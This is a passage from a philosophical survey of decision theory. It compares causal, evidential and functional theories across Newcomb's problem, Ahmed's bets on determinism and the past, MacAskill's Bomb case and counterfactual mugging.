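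Spohn then removes the decision node to get back to an ordinary graph. The act and the prediction no longer have a common cause in the graph but are still correlated, so he represents the correlation with an arrow from the act to the prediction, which he calls a "shadow arrow". If arrows always followed the time order, this one would run from the prediction to the act, and the rule that deletes arrows into acts would remove it, while keeping an arrow from the act to a later effect of the same decision. Spohn thinks this difference in timing shouldn't matter, because the causal structure is the same in both cases, so he makes all such arrows start at the act. The causal theorist's usual calculation on the reduced graph then favours taking one box.

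This doesn't make Spohn an evidentialist. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, he thinks a person who has the desire should smoke. He advises against smoking only if the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, and in that case he thinks a rational person wouldn't have the desire either.

An obvious objection to Spohn's account is that the agent in Newcomb's story hears about the boxes only after the predictor has acted. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that she discovers this when she deliberates. He compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which someone can hold for years without considering the question. He admits this may be the weak part of his account.

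The appeal to a standing commitment seems weak. A commitment that the predictor can observe before the agent has heard of the boxes is very like a disposition, and causal theorists already grant that a one-boxing disposition is worth having. They ask what she should do now. Spohn doesn't allow a second decision about the same act, because an agent who expects to decide again hasn't decided yet. But if she is standing in front of the boxes with the question still open, then by this standard she hasn't decided, and her decision comes too late to influence the prediction.

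Another problem is that Spohn's reduced model leaves out something the agent knows. Spohn, like Eells, assumes that she is certain of her own decision situation. Given that knowledge, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction in Spohn's graph either. The shadow arrow appears only because the reduced model omits this self-knowledge. Spohn argues that the self-knowledge plays no part in determining the best act, but a two-boxer can reply that an agent shouldn't ignore something she knows when it would remove the correlation.

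Spohn has described a version of the story in which a causal theorist decides early enough for her decision to influence the forecast, so she should decide on one box. The usual vignette doesn't say that she decides that early, and it reads more naturally if she doesn't.

### The case for two boxes on the common-cause graph

Gallow's retelling of the story makes the two-boxer's position vivid. You are holding an envelope containing a cheque that is yours to keep. An evil genius asks you for £1,000. Years ago, she scanned your brain, and she wrote the cheque for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay and for £1,000 if she predicted that you wouldn't. She is right 60% of the time. Under EDT, paying is worth £599,400 and refusing £400,600, so you should pay. But the amount is already written on the cheque, and paying her won't change it.

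One could resist this by denying that the contents are settled. A column in Scientific American (1974) discussed this possibility using Schrödinger's cat, which on one view of quantum mechanics is neither alive nor dead until someone makes a measurement. It then asked what the agent should choose if she knows that other people can see into the box from the other side.

Many of the magazine's readers objected that the dominance argument assumes that the boxes' contents are probabilistically independent of the choice. Wolpert and Benford's proof attributes the same assumption to the two-boxer, but a causal theorist doesn't have to accept it. She uses two distributions. The first is an observer's, which includes the 99% correlation and correctly describes what people do. She gets the second by deleting the arrow from the disposition to the act, and the prediction is independent of the act only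 in the second. Since she doesn't need one distribution to be accurate and also make the prediction independent of the act, the proof doesn't show that her position is inconsistent.

A causal theorist deletes the arrow to isolate the effects of her act. She doesn't have to believe that her disposition has stopped influencing her or that nobody can predict her. Reuben Stern, another contributor to the collection that Gallow reviews, suggests that anyone who thinks she shouldn't pay the evil genius should also think that perhaps the genius can't predict her choice. He concludes that evidential and causal theorists disagree about the nature of choice and not about the norms of rationality. Gallow rejects this conclusion. Predictability matters only to the evidential theorist, who will pay if she is predictable and refuse if she has some unpredictable way of choosing. A causal theorist will refuse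 in both cases, because refusing leaves her £1,000 better off whichever cheque she holds.

Other contributors disagree about what counts as a Newcomb problem. José Luis Bermúdez reserves the name for cases in which EDT and CDT recommend different choices, and he doubts that realistic cases qualify, for reasons close to the tickle defence. Gallow gives examples of apparent real cases, including voters who take their own turnout as a sign that like-minded people are voting too, and Calvinists who take resisting temptation as a sign that they are predestined for heaven.

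James Joyce gives five conditions for a Newcomb problem. One is that for each act there is an earlier brain state, and the agent is certain that she will perform the act if and only if she was in that state. Another is that she believes the prediction is correlated with the brain state. He also rules out backward causation. These conditions describe a common-cause graph. Joyce rightly complains that authors haven't been clear enough about which problem they are discussing, but EDT and CDT still disagree about his version. The graph removes the conflict between dominance and expected utility only for someone who already calculates expected utility with CDT's formula.

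Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argue, more radically, that the circumstances of the story generate a regress, so the problem is ill-formed and has no solution. The physical arrangement, at least, doesn't seem contradictory, since a programmer could run an agent's code once to determine how to fill the boxes and then again to make the choice.

### Submitting the code

A commenter on LessWrong used programs of this kind to argue that the dispute comes entirely from underspecified English. On one reading, the agent has to submit code that takes either one box or two, and the predictor can test-run that code any number of times, so she should submit code that takes one box. On the other reading, a bug makes the predictor base its forecast on someone else's unrelated choice, so she should take both boxes. The commenter thought that one-boxers had the first reading in mind and two-boxers the second,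 and that an imperfect predictor was just a mixture of the two.

Causal theorists can accept both recommendations. Submitting code causes the forecast, so CDT favours one-boxing code. With the bug, there is no link between the code and the forecast, so CDT favours two-boxing code. CDT can also handle the mixture. Let m be the probability that the predictor runs the submitted code, and suppose that its forecast is otherwise unrelated to her. One-boxing code gains $1,000,000 with probability m, while two-boxing code gains an extra $1,000 whatever happens. She should therefore submit one-boxing code if m is greater than 0.1%. If the unrelated forecasts are equally likely to be "one box" and "two boxes", this threshold corresponds to an accuracy of 50.05%, the same as in EDT's calculation.

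But the agent in Newcomb's story hears about the boxes and chooses after the predictor has finished, so she doesn't submit any code. The commenter thought that if the predictor can simulate her accurately, her choice is just the submitted code running, so the problem is the same. Another participant replied that a causal theorist takes both boxes, because intervening on the act leaves the earlier forecast unchanged. The commenter's two readings have uncontroversial answers because neither includes this situation. Mixing them doesn't help, because m measures how likely the predictor is to have run her code, and the dispute is about whether she should now reason as if she were still choosing that code.

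The discussion identified one detail missing from the story, which is how the predictor treats players who randomise. If players decide by tossing a fair coin, no predictor can be right more than half the time unless it can also predict the coin. One participant suggested that the predictor might leave the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise, or put in a share of the million equal to their probability of one-boxing. Either rule would fill the gap, and EDT would still recommend taking one box and CDT taking two.

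The story also doesn't say what the predictor knows. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) considers a player who believes that the predictor applies Bayes' rule to all the data she has and possibly more. Hoang proves that whether one-boxing is best for her depends on her prior beliefs about the extra data. Even a theorist who doesn't need a causal graph may therefore need to know more about the predictor than its track record.

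The commenter gave another reason for refusing to treat choosing after an accurate prediction as a separate case. If the predictor already knows that the agent will take both boxes, the commenter argued, she can't take just one.

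## Problems in which the act is already determined

If an agent can't take one box once the predictor knows she will take two, it seems pointless to ask what she should do. *Reference Post*, a short forum entry, calls a decision problem trivial when the agent has only one option, in which case the natural advice is to take it. By this definition, every problem becomes trivial once the agent and the world are completely specified, for example by the source code of both the agent and the predictor.

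In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other. The predictor never makes a mistake and supplies the million only if it has predicted one-boxing, so she will take only the box containing the million. Taking both boxes and leaving with $1,001,000 would contradict the description of the problem.

If "What should she do?" means "Which acts are consistent with the description?", the answer is to take one box. This nearly follows from the stipulations alone, but it isn't useful advice, since she was going to take one box anyway. On the other reading, the question is about a set of imagined situations, one for each act, which somebody has to add because the description doesn't include them.

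### Three ways to add the missing alternative

CDT adds the alternative by cutting the arrows into the act and setting it to "both boxes". Nothing else changes, so the million stays in the box and the predictor turns out to be wrong. FDT supposes that the agent's procedure returns "both boxes" when she sees the million. The predictor's model of that procedure then returns the same output, and the box is empty, even though she has seen that it is full. *Reference Post* also describes an "erasure" approach, which removes an assumption from the story until more than one act is consistent with what is left. The result depends on which assumption the modeller removes:

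| Method | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT: change the act only | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT: change the procedure's output | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Erase "the predictor never errs" | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Erase "she sees the million" | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Every method drops one of the story's stipulations, either the predictor's perfection or what the agent has seen, and nothing in the story determines which to drop.

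*Reference Post* applies the same distinction to fatalism. A student with an exam in a week reasons that the start of the universe settled whether she will pass, so she may as well go to the beach. Her mistake is to combine two choices with a single outcome. Only one outcome will actually happen, but she will also do only one thing. If she considers alternatives, she has two choices, each with its own outcome.

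### Acts with probability zero

EDT has no obvious way to add the alternative. Its formula divides by the probability of the act, and once the agent has seen the million, the probability of taking both boxes is zero. The value of two-boxing then depends on 0/0. Fusco notes in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that the usual ratio formula doesn't define probabilities conditional on an act with probability zero, although other treatments extend the definition to cover them.

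A defender of EDT could accept this and choose the only act that has a value. *Reference Post* suggests that EDT arguably takes the literal reading anyway, because it treats the agent's act like any other fact in the problem. This is also why Di Lavore and Román's program took one box when both boxes were transparent. But the same policy would justify some terrible choices. Suppose an agent can have either $1 or $10 and is somehow certain that she will take the $1. EDT assigns no value to taking the $10, so she takes the $1, as she was certain she would.

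Another repair is to give every act a small probability, perhaps by supposing that the agent's hand sometimes slips. If the predictor foresees the slips, this doesn't help, because the box will be empty whenever she is going to slip. If it doesn't foresee them, it is no longer perfect, and EDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does when a predictor is only very accurate. This holds even if slips happen once in a billion trials, so making the predictor very slightly fallible reverses the recommendation that EDT gave by default.

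One can also treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. This works if an act has probability zero but is still possible, just as a dart could land on one exact point, but not if the description rules the act out. No probability function defines what the agent should expect if she takes both boxes, the million is there, and the predictor is right.

### A forecast that the agent can read

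A different problem arises when the agent can respond to the forecast. *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, a forum essay, describes a person about to choose between two options, M and N. A perfect predictor examines her, writes down the letter she will choose, and hands her the paper. It isn't clear what would stop her from reading the letter and choosing the other option. Most people could do this, and so could a two-line program, but then the "perfect" predictor would always be wrong.

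Forecasting a probability doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the predictor writes down a probability p that she will choose M, and she chooses N if p is above one half and M otherwise. Her actual probability of choosing M is then 0 if p is above one half and 1 otherwise, so no forecast is correct. But a correct forecast exists if her probability of choosing M varies continuously with p. For example, if she chooses M with probability 1 − p, a forecast of one half is correct.

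A commenter on the essay replied that the predictor can still know exactly what she will do. It may know that she will choose N if it writes M, M if it writes N, and M if it writes nothing, but it can't write down the letter she will choose. I think this is right about prediction in general, but a problem is inconsistent if it stipulates that the predictor always writes a letter, that the letter is always correct, that she reads it before choosing, and that she does the opposite of what she reads. If the modeller drops the requirement that the predictor reveal a correct forecast, the problem becomes consistent again, and the predictor still knows as much as before.

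The transparent boxes raise the same issue, because the agent can tell what the forecast was by looking at them. Suppose the predictor forecasts her actual choice and fills the box accordingly. There are four ways she might respond to what she sees:

| Her response | Would a forecast of one box come true? | Would a forecast of two boxes come true? |
|---|---|---|
| One box whatever she sees | Yes | No |
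| Both boxes whatever she sees | No | Yes |
| One box if full, both if empty | Yes | Yes |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | No | No |

An agent of the last kind makes a perfect predictor impossible. With an agent of the third kind, either forecast would be correct, and the story doesn't determine which one the predictor makes. The modeller can fix both problems by having the predictor forecast only what the agent would do if she saw the million, and fill the box if she would take only one. Each response then leads to exactly one history. The commenter made the similar point that a predictor can only forecast what she will do conditional on what it writes.

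In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't see the forecast. But the essay points out that if she treats her deliberation as evidence about what she will do, it is also evidence about a reliable forecast. Whether this causes trouble may depend on how the predictor works. One program in the literature cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it finds a proof, within a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates with a copy of itself, so two agents can predict each other without contradiction.

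### Betting on the laws of nature

A problem can be trivial without a predictor. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time fix everything that happens at every other time. The distant past and the laws then allow only one of the agent's acts, though she doesn't know which.

Undefined values can then arise in CDT too, at least in Lewis's version, which relies on dependency hypotheses. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* quotes Brian Hedden's observation that a hypothesis about everything beyond the agent's influence would include the past and the laws. It would therefore rule out some of her acts, and the value of those acts under that hypothesis would be undefined.

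Causal theorists who use counterfactuals can still ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but they have to decide what else would have been different. Most follow Lewis's 1979 account, on which the past would have been the same until shortly before the act. Then a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, would have led her to act differently.

Arif Ahmed designed two bets that pose problems for this version of CDT. They are easiest to compare if the agent has the same two acts in both, raising her hand or keeping it down. Let L be a set of deterministic laws that she is almost certain are true, and let H be a proposition about the distant past. L and H together entail that she raises her hand, while L and not-H entail that she keeps it down. She cannot influence whether H or L is true.

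In the first bet, raising her hand wins $1 if L is true, and keeping it down wins $1 if L is false. She should surely raise her hand. To see what CDT recommends, suppose first that L is true and she raises it. She wins, but she would also have won by keeping it down, because the past would have been the same and L would have been false. If L is true and she keeps her hand down, she loses, but she would also have lost by raising it, because L would again have been false. If L is false and would be false whatever she did, she wins only by keeping her hand down.

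Suppose she is 99% confident in L and thinks she is 50% likely to raise her hand, whether or not L is true. Under CDT, raising it is worth 49.5 cents, and keeping it down is worth 49.5 + 1 = 50.5 cents. Under CDT, she should therefore bet against something she is 99% sure of and can't affect. Under EDT, raising her hand is worth 99 cents, and keeping it down is worth 1 cent.

### Betting on the past

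Ahmed's second bet is on H:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $1 | −$10 |
| Keep hand down | $10 | −$1 |

An agent is deciding whether to raise her hand, and her payoff also depends on whether H, a proposition about the past, is true. Keeping her hand down pays $9 more whether or not H is true, so CDT recommends keeping it down. But she is almost certain that if she raises her hand, H is true and she wins $1, and that if she keeps it down, H is false and she loses $1. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* compares CDT's choice to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

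Some causal theorists do not find the recommendation absurd. Adam Elga argues that the dominance argument for two-boxing applies here just as well as it does in Newcomb's problem, so anyone sympathetic to CDT has some reason to accept the recommendation. The payoffs support his argument, because they are the same as in a Newcomb problem where the large prize is $11, the small prize is $9, and the agent pays $10 to play.

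A causal theorist might instead hold the laws fixed and let the past differ slightly, as Cian Dorr's account of counterfactuals does. CDT then gives the expected answers to both of Ahmed's bets, but Kment constructs another bet to defeat this version. The payoffs are those in the table, but the bet is now on whether the laws, whatever they are, and the actual state of the world at noon yesterday together entail that the agent raises her hand. If the laws would have been the same whatever she did, her act doesn't affect whether this proposition is true. CDT therefore recommends keeping her hand down, which is $9 better whether the proposition is true or false. But an agent who is certain of determinism knows that keeping her hand down will lose her $1.

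### Elga's proof

Elga also gives a more general argument, which Fusco sets out in detail. It combines the bet on the laws with a Newcomb problem in which H replaces the forecast. In the Newcomb problem, the agent gets a large prize if H is true, whatever she does, and a small bonus if she keeps her hand down. A causal theorist would presumably want her to raise her hand in the bet on the laws and keep it down in the Newcomb problem, however small the bonus.

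Elga proves that no single way of supposing an act can give both answers, as long as supposing an act never gives any probability to a combination that L rules out. Write P(X if raise) for the probability of X on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P(X if keep) for its probability on the supposition that she keeps it down. The proof comes down to three steps:

1. P(L if raise) ≤ P(H if raise), because if she raises her hand and L is true, H must be true.
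2. P(H if raise) ≤ P(H if keep), because otherwise raising her hand would be better in the Newcomb problem for a small enough bonus.
3. P(H if keep) ≤ P(not L if keep), because if she keeps her hand down and H is true, L must be false.

It follows that P(L if raise) is no greater than P(not L if keep). These are her chances of winning the first bet by raising her hand and by keeping it down, so raising her hand can't be the better choice.

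EDT avoids the contradiction by recommending that she raise her hand in the Newcomb problem. Lewis's version of CDT avoids it by having her bet against the laws. Interventions on a causal graph give both answers that causal theorists want, because do(raise) leaves the probabilities of H and L unchanged. But they also give some probability to a history in which L is true, H is false, and she raises her hand. L rules out that history, much as a perfect predictor rules out taking both boxes when the million is visible.

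### Changing one's mind before acting

Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof shows that an agent can't make both choices using the same probabilities. But in problems like Death in Damascus, the agent's probabilities change as she becomes more confident about what she will do, so she could begin both problems with the same probabilities and have different ones by the time she acts.

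In Fusco's example, an agent in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that she would go. From long habit, she is 75% confident she will stay. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. As she settles on staying, she becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and the value of staying rises to $10.

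In a second problem, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it predicted that she would stay, and $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus whatever it predicted. Going is now worth $5 more than staying, whatever her level of confidence, so she takes the bus and becomes confident that the $20 isn't there. She began both problems with the same probabilities, made different choices, and ended with different probabilities.

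In the first problem, Skyrms's model of deliberation keeps the agent in Hoboken because her confidence moves only towards whichever act currently looks better. Fusco prefers a more permissive rule, which allows any act that still looks at least as good as the others once the agent is confident that she will do it. This rule also lets the agent take the bus and collect $15.

If she faced both of Elga's problems at once, her total payoff would be the sum of the two, and keeping her hand down would still dominate only if the bonus was larger than the prize for betting correctly on L. With a bonus of $1,000 and a prize of $2,000, Fusco's rule allows her to raise her hand. If the prize is $100 instead, she should keep it down.

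The New Jersey example shows that the same starting point can lead to different choices, but it doesn't fully answer Elga, because the three steps of the proof apply to whatever probabilities the agent ends up with. If the past stays fixed when she evaluates the bet on the laws, H is equally likely on both suppositions, so raising her hand can't be better, however confident she becomes that she will do it. Fusco therefore also needs the past to vary with the supposed act in that bet. Fusco deliberately says little about what supposing an act changes, and argues that cases like the New Jersey one don't require an answer. That is true of a bet on a forecast, but the bet on L does require one.

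### Should the agent ignore the possibility that her act is determined?

James Joyce defends CDT's advice about the bet on the past differently. He argues that if L is true, one of the agent's apparent options is impossible, so she isn't really facing a decision. She should therefore evaluate her acts assuming that L is false, in which case keeping her hand down is clearly better.

Kment objects that the past and the laws might determine a person's act by determining that she makes a genuine decision to do it. Kment also describes a bet in which Joyce's reasoning would be very expensive. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. Someone who considers only the possibility that determinism is false will bet against it to win $1, even if she is nearly certain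 that determinism is true.

Kment's own theory holds fixed everything that the agent's decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. It evaluates each act on the assumption that those facts leave the act possible. If w is the probability, on that assumption, that the facts determine whether she does a, then:

U(a) = w × (EDT's value for a if they do) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value for a if they don't)

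This gives the expected answers to both of Ahmed's bets. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on what the agent thinks about determinism. In the earlier case, the predictor is 99% accurate and she is equally likely to take one box or two. She should use CDT's values ($500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two) if she is certain that nothing determines her act, and EDT's ($990,000 and $11,000) if she is certain that something does.

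Kment considers the objection that the recommendation changes too suddenly. Even if the past makes one of the agent's acts 99%, 99.9% or 99.99% likely, she should still take both boxes, but once she is certain that the past determines her act completely, she should take only one. Kment replies that the relevant probability changes just as suddenly. The probability that the opaque box is full, assuming that one-boxing is possible, jumps from 50% to 99% at the same point.

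The theory also supports two-boxing less often than this example suggests, because hardly anybody is certain that determinism is false. Suppose the agent assigns determinism a probability of 1% and everything else stays the same. When she evaluates one-boxing, she excludes the 0.5% chance that something determines her to take two boxes, so w is 0.5/99.5, or about 0.5%. By symmetry, w is the same for two-boxing. One box is then worth about $502,500 and two boxes about $498,500. In this example, she should take one box if her credence in determinism is higher than about 0.2%.

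The theory can also require the agent to deny something she thinks is probably true. In another of Kment's cases, she must assert or deny L and wants to say something true. There is a 60% chance that L is true and determines that she denies it, a 10% chance that L is true and determines that she asserts it, and a 30% chance that L is false and nothing determines what she says. To evaluate asserting L, she excludes the first possibility, which leaves a 10/40 = 25% chance that L is true. To evaluate denying it, she excludes the second, which leaves a 30/90 = 33% chance that L is false. She should therefore deny L, although she thinks it is 70% likely to be true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but I doubt that many causal theorists would.

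### Letting the context decide

McNamara keeps CDT's formula and blames the usual account of counterfactuals. What we hold fixed when we evaluate a counterfactual often depends on context. In an example from W. V. Quine, it can sound right to say that if Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons, if we are thinking of the weapons of the Korean War. It can also sound right to say that he would have used catapults, if we are thinking of the weapons of his own time.

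On McNamara's account, a decision problem makes certain questions salient, and the agent holds their answers fixed. Her acts must not influence the answers, and every answer must be compatible with every act. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true. If she holds the answer fixed, she should bet on L. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, and she should take both boxes if she holds that amount fixed.

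The bet on the past raises two questions. One is whether H is true, and holding the answer fixed favours keeping her hand down. But the same bet also fits this table:

| | L is true | L is false, H is true | L is false, H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $1 | $1 | −$10 |
| Keep hand down | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |

Since she is almost certain that L is true, this table favours raising her hand. She can't hold the answers to both questions fixed, because H and L together rule out keeping her hand down. McNamara's solution holds fixed only what the two questions have in common, which here is nothing. The probability of each counterfactual then equals the corresponding conditional probability, so CDT agrees with EDT. Raising her hand is worth about $1 and keeping it down is worth about −$1, so she should raise it.

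This gives intuitive answers in Ahmed's cases, but the answers depend heavily on which questions count as salient. In Elga's Newcomb problem, where H replaces the forecast, the agent could draw a table with the same three columns. Given L, a raised hand guarantees the large prize and a lowered hand guarantees only the bonus. If both questions are salient there too, McNamara's theory seems to favour raising her hand, which is equivalent to one-boxing. To avoid this, McNamara would have to explain why the question about L is salient in one problem and not in the other.

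McNamara expects some philosophers to say that the bet on the past isn't a well-posed problem, and others to say that CDT has no single answer to it. McNamara has some sympathy with the second view but doesn't adopt it, because raising her hand seems so clearly right.

### What a problem statement has to hold fixed

Most everyday decisions don't require settling any of this. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella gets the same answer whether she imagines a tiny miracle in her brain or a tiny difference in the distant past, since neither affects the rain or how wet she would get. The choice between the two matters when her payoff depends on the laws, or on a fact about the past that is closely tied to her act.

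In these cases, the question "what would happen if she raised her hand?" is incomplete without a rule for what to hold fixed. The agent may know the payoffs, how likely L is, and that she can't influence L or H. Causal theorists can agree on all of this and still assign different values to the outcomes of raising her hand. So a problem statement that lists only the causal facts is not always complete for CDT.

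Adding a rule makes the problem complete but no longer neutral between versions of CDT. In the bet on the past, she keeps her hand down if the rule holds the past fixed and allows a miracle, and raises it if the rule holds the laws fixed instead. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* informally conjectures that for any problem you think CDT or EDT gets wrong, someone has published either a version of the theory that gives the answer you prefer or an argument that your answer is mistaken. The literature on Ahmed's bets fits this well. Even someone who is sure that only causal consequences matter still has to choose between these rules, because the story doesn't specify one.

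## Whether functional and causal theories answer the same problem

Causal theorists who disagree about Ahmed's bets still agree about who is choosing and when, but causal and functional theorists may disagree about both. One side might start the problem before the agent has observed anything, and the other only when she acts. One side might also take the agent to be one person in one room, and the other a procedure that runs in several places. If so, the same vignette could give them two different formal problems, and each side could be right about its own problem.

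### A visible bomb

The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a case called Bomb as an objection to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict her choice, and put a bomb in the left box if and only if the prediction was "right". The predictor erred only once in every trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions, and left a note saying that the prediction was "right". The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

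Once the agent sees the bomb, taking the left-hand box would kill her and taking the right-hand box would cost her $100. CDT and EDT recommend the right-hand box, while FDT recommends the left.

FDT's reason becomes clear if we compare policies from before she sees the boxes. Assume the predictor forecast what she would do if she saw a bomb, and that she takes the left-hand box whenever it is empty. Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as losing her life.

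| Policy | Expected loss before she sees the boxes | Loss once she sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Left, even if there is a bomb | D ÷ 10²⁴ | D |
| Right, if there is a bomb | Just under $100 | $100 |

If she has the first policy, the predictor almost certainly foresees it and leaves the box empty, so she pays nothing. If she has the second, the predictor almost certainly plants the bomb, and she pays $100. The first policy has the lower expected loss unless D is more than about $10²⁶. If D is $10 million, the first policy's expected loss is far less than a billionth of a cent.

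The conflict doesn't depend on the extreme numbers in the bomb case. One reader of the critique objected that people react badly to tiny chances of horrible outcomes. Most would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had the same chance of burning them to death. But the conflict remains if a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb and the predictor errs 1% of the time. Beforehand, the expected loss is $10 for the "left" policy and $99 for the "right" policy. Once the agent sees the fine, the left-hand box costs $1,000 and the right-hand box costs $100.

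The conflict depends on what the simulation saw, which the story doesn't specify. Wei Dai raised this point in reply to MacAskill. Dai devised updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that ranks policies by the probabilities the agent held before observing anything. Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty left-hand box. She took it, so the predictor forecast "left" and planted no bomb. The real agent can then see a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake, whatever she would do on seeing one. Her policy for bombs matters only in that case, where the left-hand box would kill her, so UDT recommends the right-hand box too.

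If the simulated agent saw a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation. Dai imagined a purely selfish agent in this position. If she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, the left-hand box will kill her. She therefore has a selfish reason to take the right-hand box. UDT can't represent this reason because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in the history is "me". The modeller therefore has to specify what the simulation saw and what kind of preferences the agent has before we can tell whether the theories disagree.

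### The prior as part of the problem

Suppose someone described Bomb using only what the agent knows after looking, namely that the left-hand box is fatal and the right-hand box costs $100. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, argued in reply to MacAskill that this is the same problem as Bomb under CDT and EDT but a very different one under FDT. On his account, FDT gives primary importance to the prior (the probabilities before the observation), while CDT and EDT give it none.

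Demski also proposed that a properly stated problem must include a well-specified way of putting agents into the situation, which Demski called the "construction". In Bomb, the construction consists of the simulation, its error rate and the rule for planting the bomb. It almost never puts an agent who would take the left-hand box in front of a bomb. If such an agent does see one, Demski thinks she is like a gambler who made a good bet, at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, and lost. However, the gambler has already staked her money, while the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 to avoid the bomb.

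Demski put the same contrast in terms of game trees. A strategy is optimal if it has the highest expected payoff from the start of the tree. It is subgame-optimal if it would also be best from each later point, with that point treated as the start of a new game. According to Demski, FDT requires a strategy to be optimal, while CDT also requires it to be subgame-optimal.

In an ordinary one-player tree, these standards hardly ever conflict, provided the player remembers what she has seen and done. The best plan from the start is also best from every point she has some chance of reaching. For example, MacAskill describes an agent who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He worried that judging by the prior would commit her to avocado. Demski replied that she is choosing a policy. If she was 70% confident that she would prefer avocado, "always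 avocado" had a 70% chance of getting her the sandwich she likes, while "whichever I turn out to like" was certain to. Soares and Fallenstein note more generally that an agent who selects policies can always imitate one who acts on her observations, but not the other way round.

Bomb is different because what the agent would do on seeing a bomb affects how likely she is to see one. Starting the problem earlier isn't enough to get FDT's answer. Suppose a causal theorist chooses a policy after the predictor has died but before she looks in the boxes. Her choice can't affect whether there is a bomb. If she is 50% confident that there is one, and D is $10 million, the "left" policy has an expected loss of $5 million and the "right" policy an expected loss of $50, so she chooses "right" even though she hasn't observed anything yet.

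Causal reasoning favours the "left" policy only if the agent's choice of policy influences the simulation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that an updateless version of CDT needs a causal model that includes the agent's decision rule as a variable. Demski's point about the prior accounts for only part of the disagreement over Bomb, because the theories also differ over what the agent controls.

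### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill's case against FDT rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield, she should choose the act with the highest utility. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy this principle, because an agent with no uncertainty doesn't need expected utility. On his view, she should take the right-hand box in Bomb. He adds that if nobody is ever completely certain, a similar principle for near-certainty would support the same argument.

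Several readers rejected Guaranteed Payoffs because of Parfit's hitchhiker. In this case, a driver who is very good at reading people finds a traveller stranded in the desert. He will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. Once in town, she is certain that paying will cost her $1,000 and leaving will cost her nothing, so under the principle she should leave without paying. The driver can foresee this, so he doesn't rescue travellers who follow the principle. One reader asked whether anyone who accepted the principle could make a credible promise.

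A causal theorist can answer as she does in Newcomb's problem. The traveller is lucky to be the sort of person who pays, but this doesn't make paying rational once she is safe. The hitchhiker case therefore shows that following Guaranteed Payoffs can leave an agent worse off, not that the principle is false. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't favour CDT or EDT, since both recommend the right-hand box, but it does assume that the problem begins when the agent acts and that her options should be judged from that point.

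### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* tests only the starting point. Omega, the usual name on LessWrong for a reliable and honest predictor, tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. On heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid it $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100. Her answer will have no other consequences.

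Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, while UDT recommends paying. TDT also recommends refusing, according to the glossary in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Since TDT has the agent choose the output of her algorithm, as UDT does, it must differ from UDT over when the problem begins.

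*Decision Theory is multifaceted* draws the case as a tree with the coin toss at its root and asks whether the root represents the moment the agent settles on a policy, her first conscious moment, the time she began collecting evidence, or the beginning of the universe. The essay also asks how changing a policy differs from any other act. If it doesn't, an agent who has seen tails could adopt a new policy of refusing.

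The choice of root can change the recommendation. If h is the probability of heads at the root, paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h) dollars, which is positive if h is greater than 1/101, about 1%. Suppose a reliable friend warned the agent before the toss that the coin was weighted and had a 99.5% chance of landing tails. If the root comes before the warning, she should pay. If it comes after, paying is worth $50 − $99.50 = −$49.50, and she should refuse.

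*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 50% in the usual calculation comes from. The agent learns only from Omega that the coin was fair, and in the original story she learns in the same conversation that it landed tails. So there may never have been a time when she knew the rules of the game and gave heads a probability of 50%. Defenders of paying can construct a hypothetical state of knowledge that includes the rules but not the result, but they then have to justify choosing that state over an earlier one. In a state from before she had heard of Omega, she would also have to consider other beings she might have met, including one that rewards people who would refuse to pay Omega.

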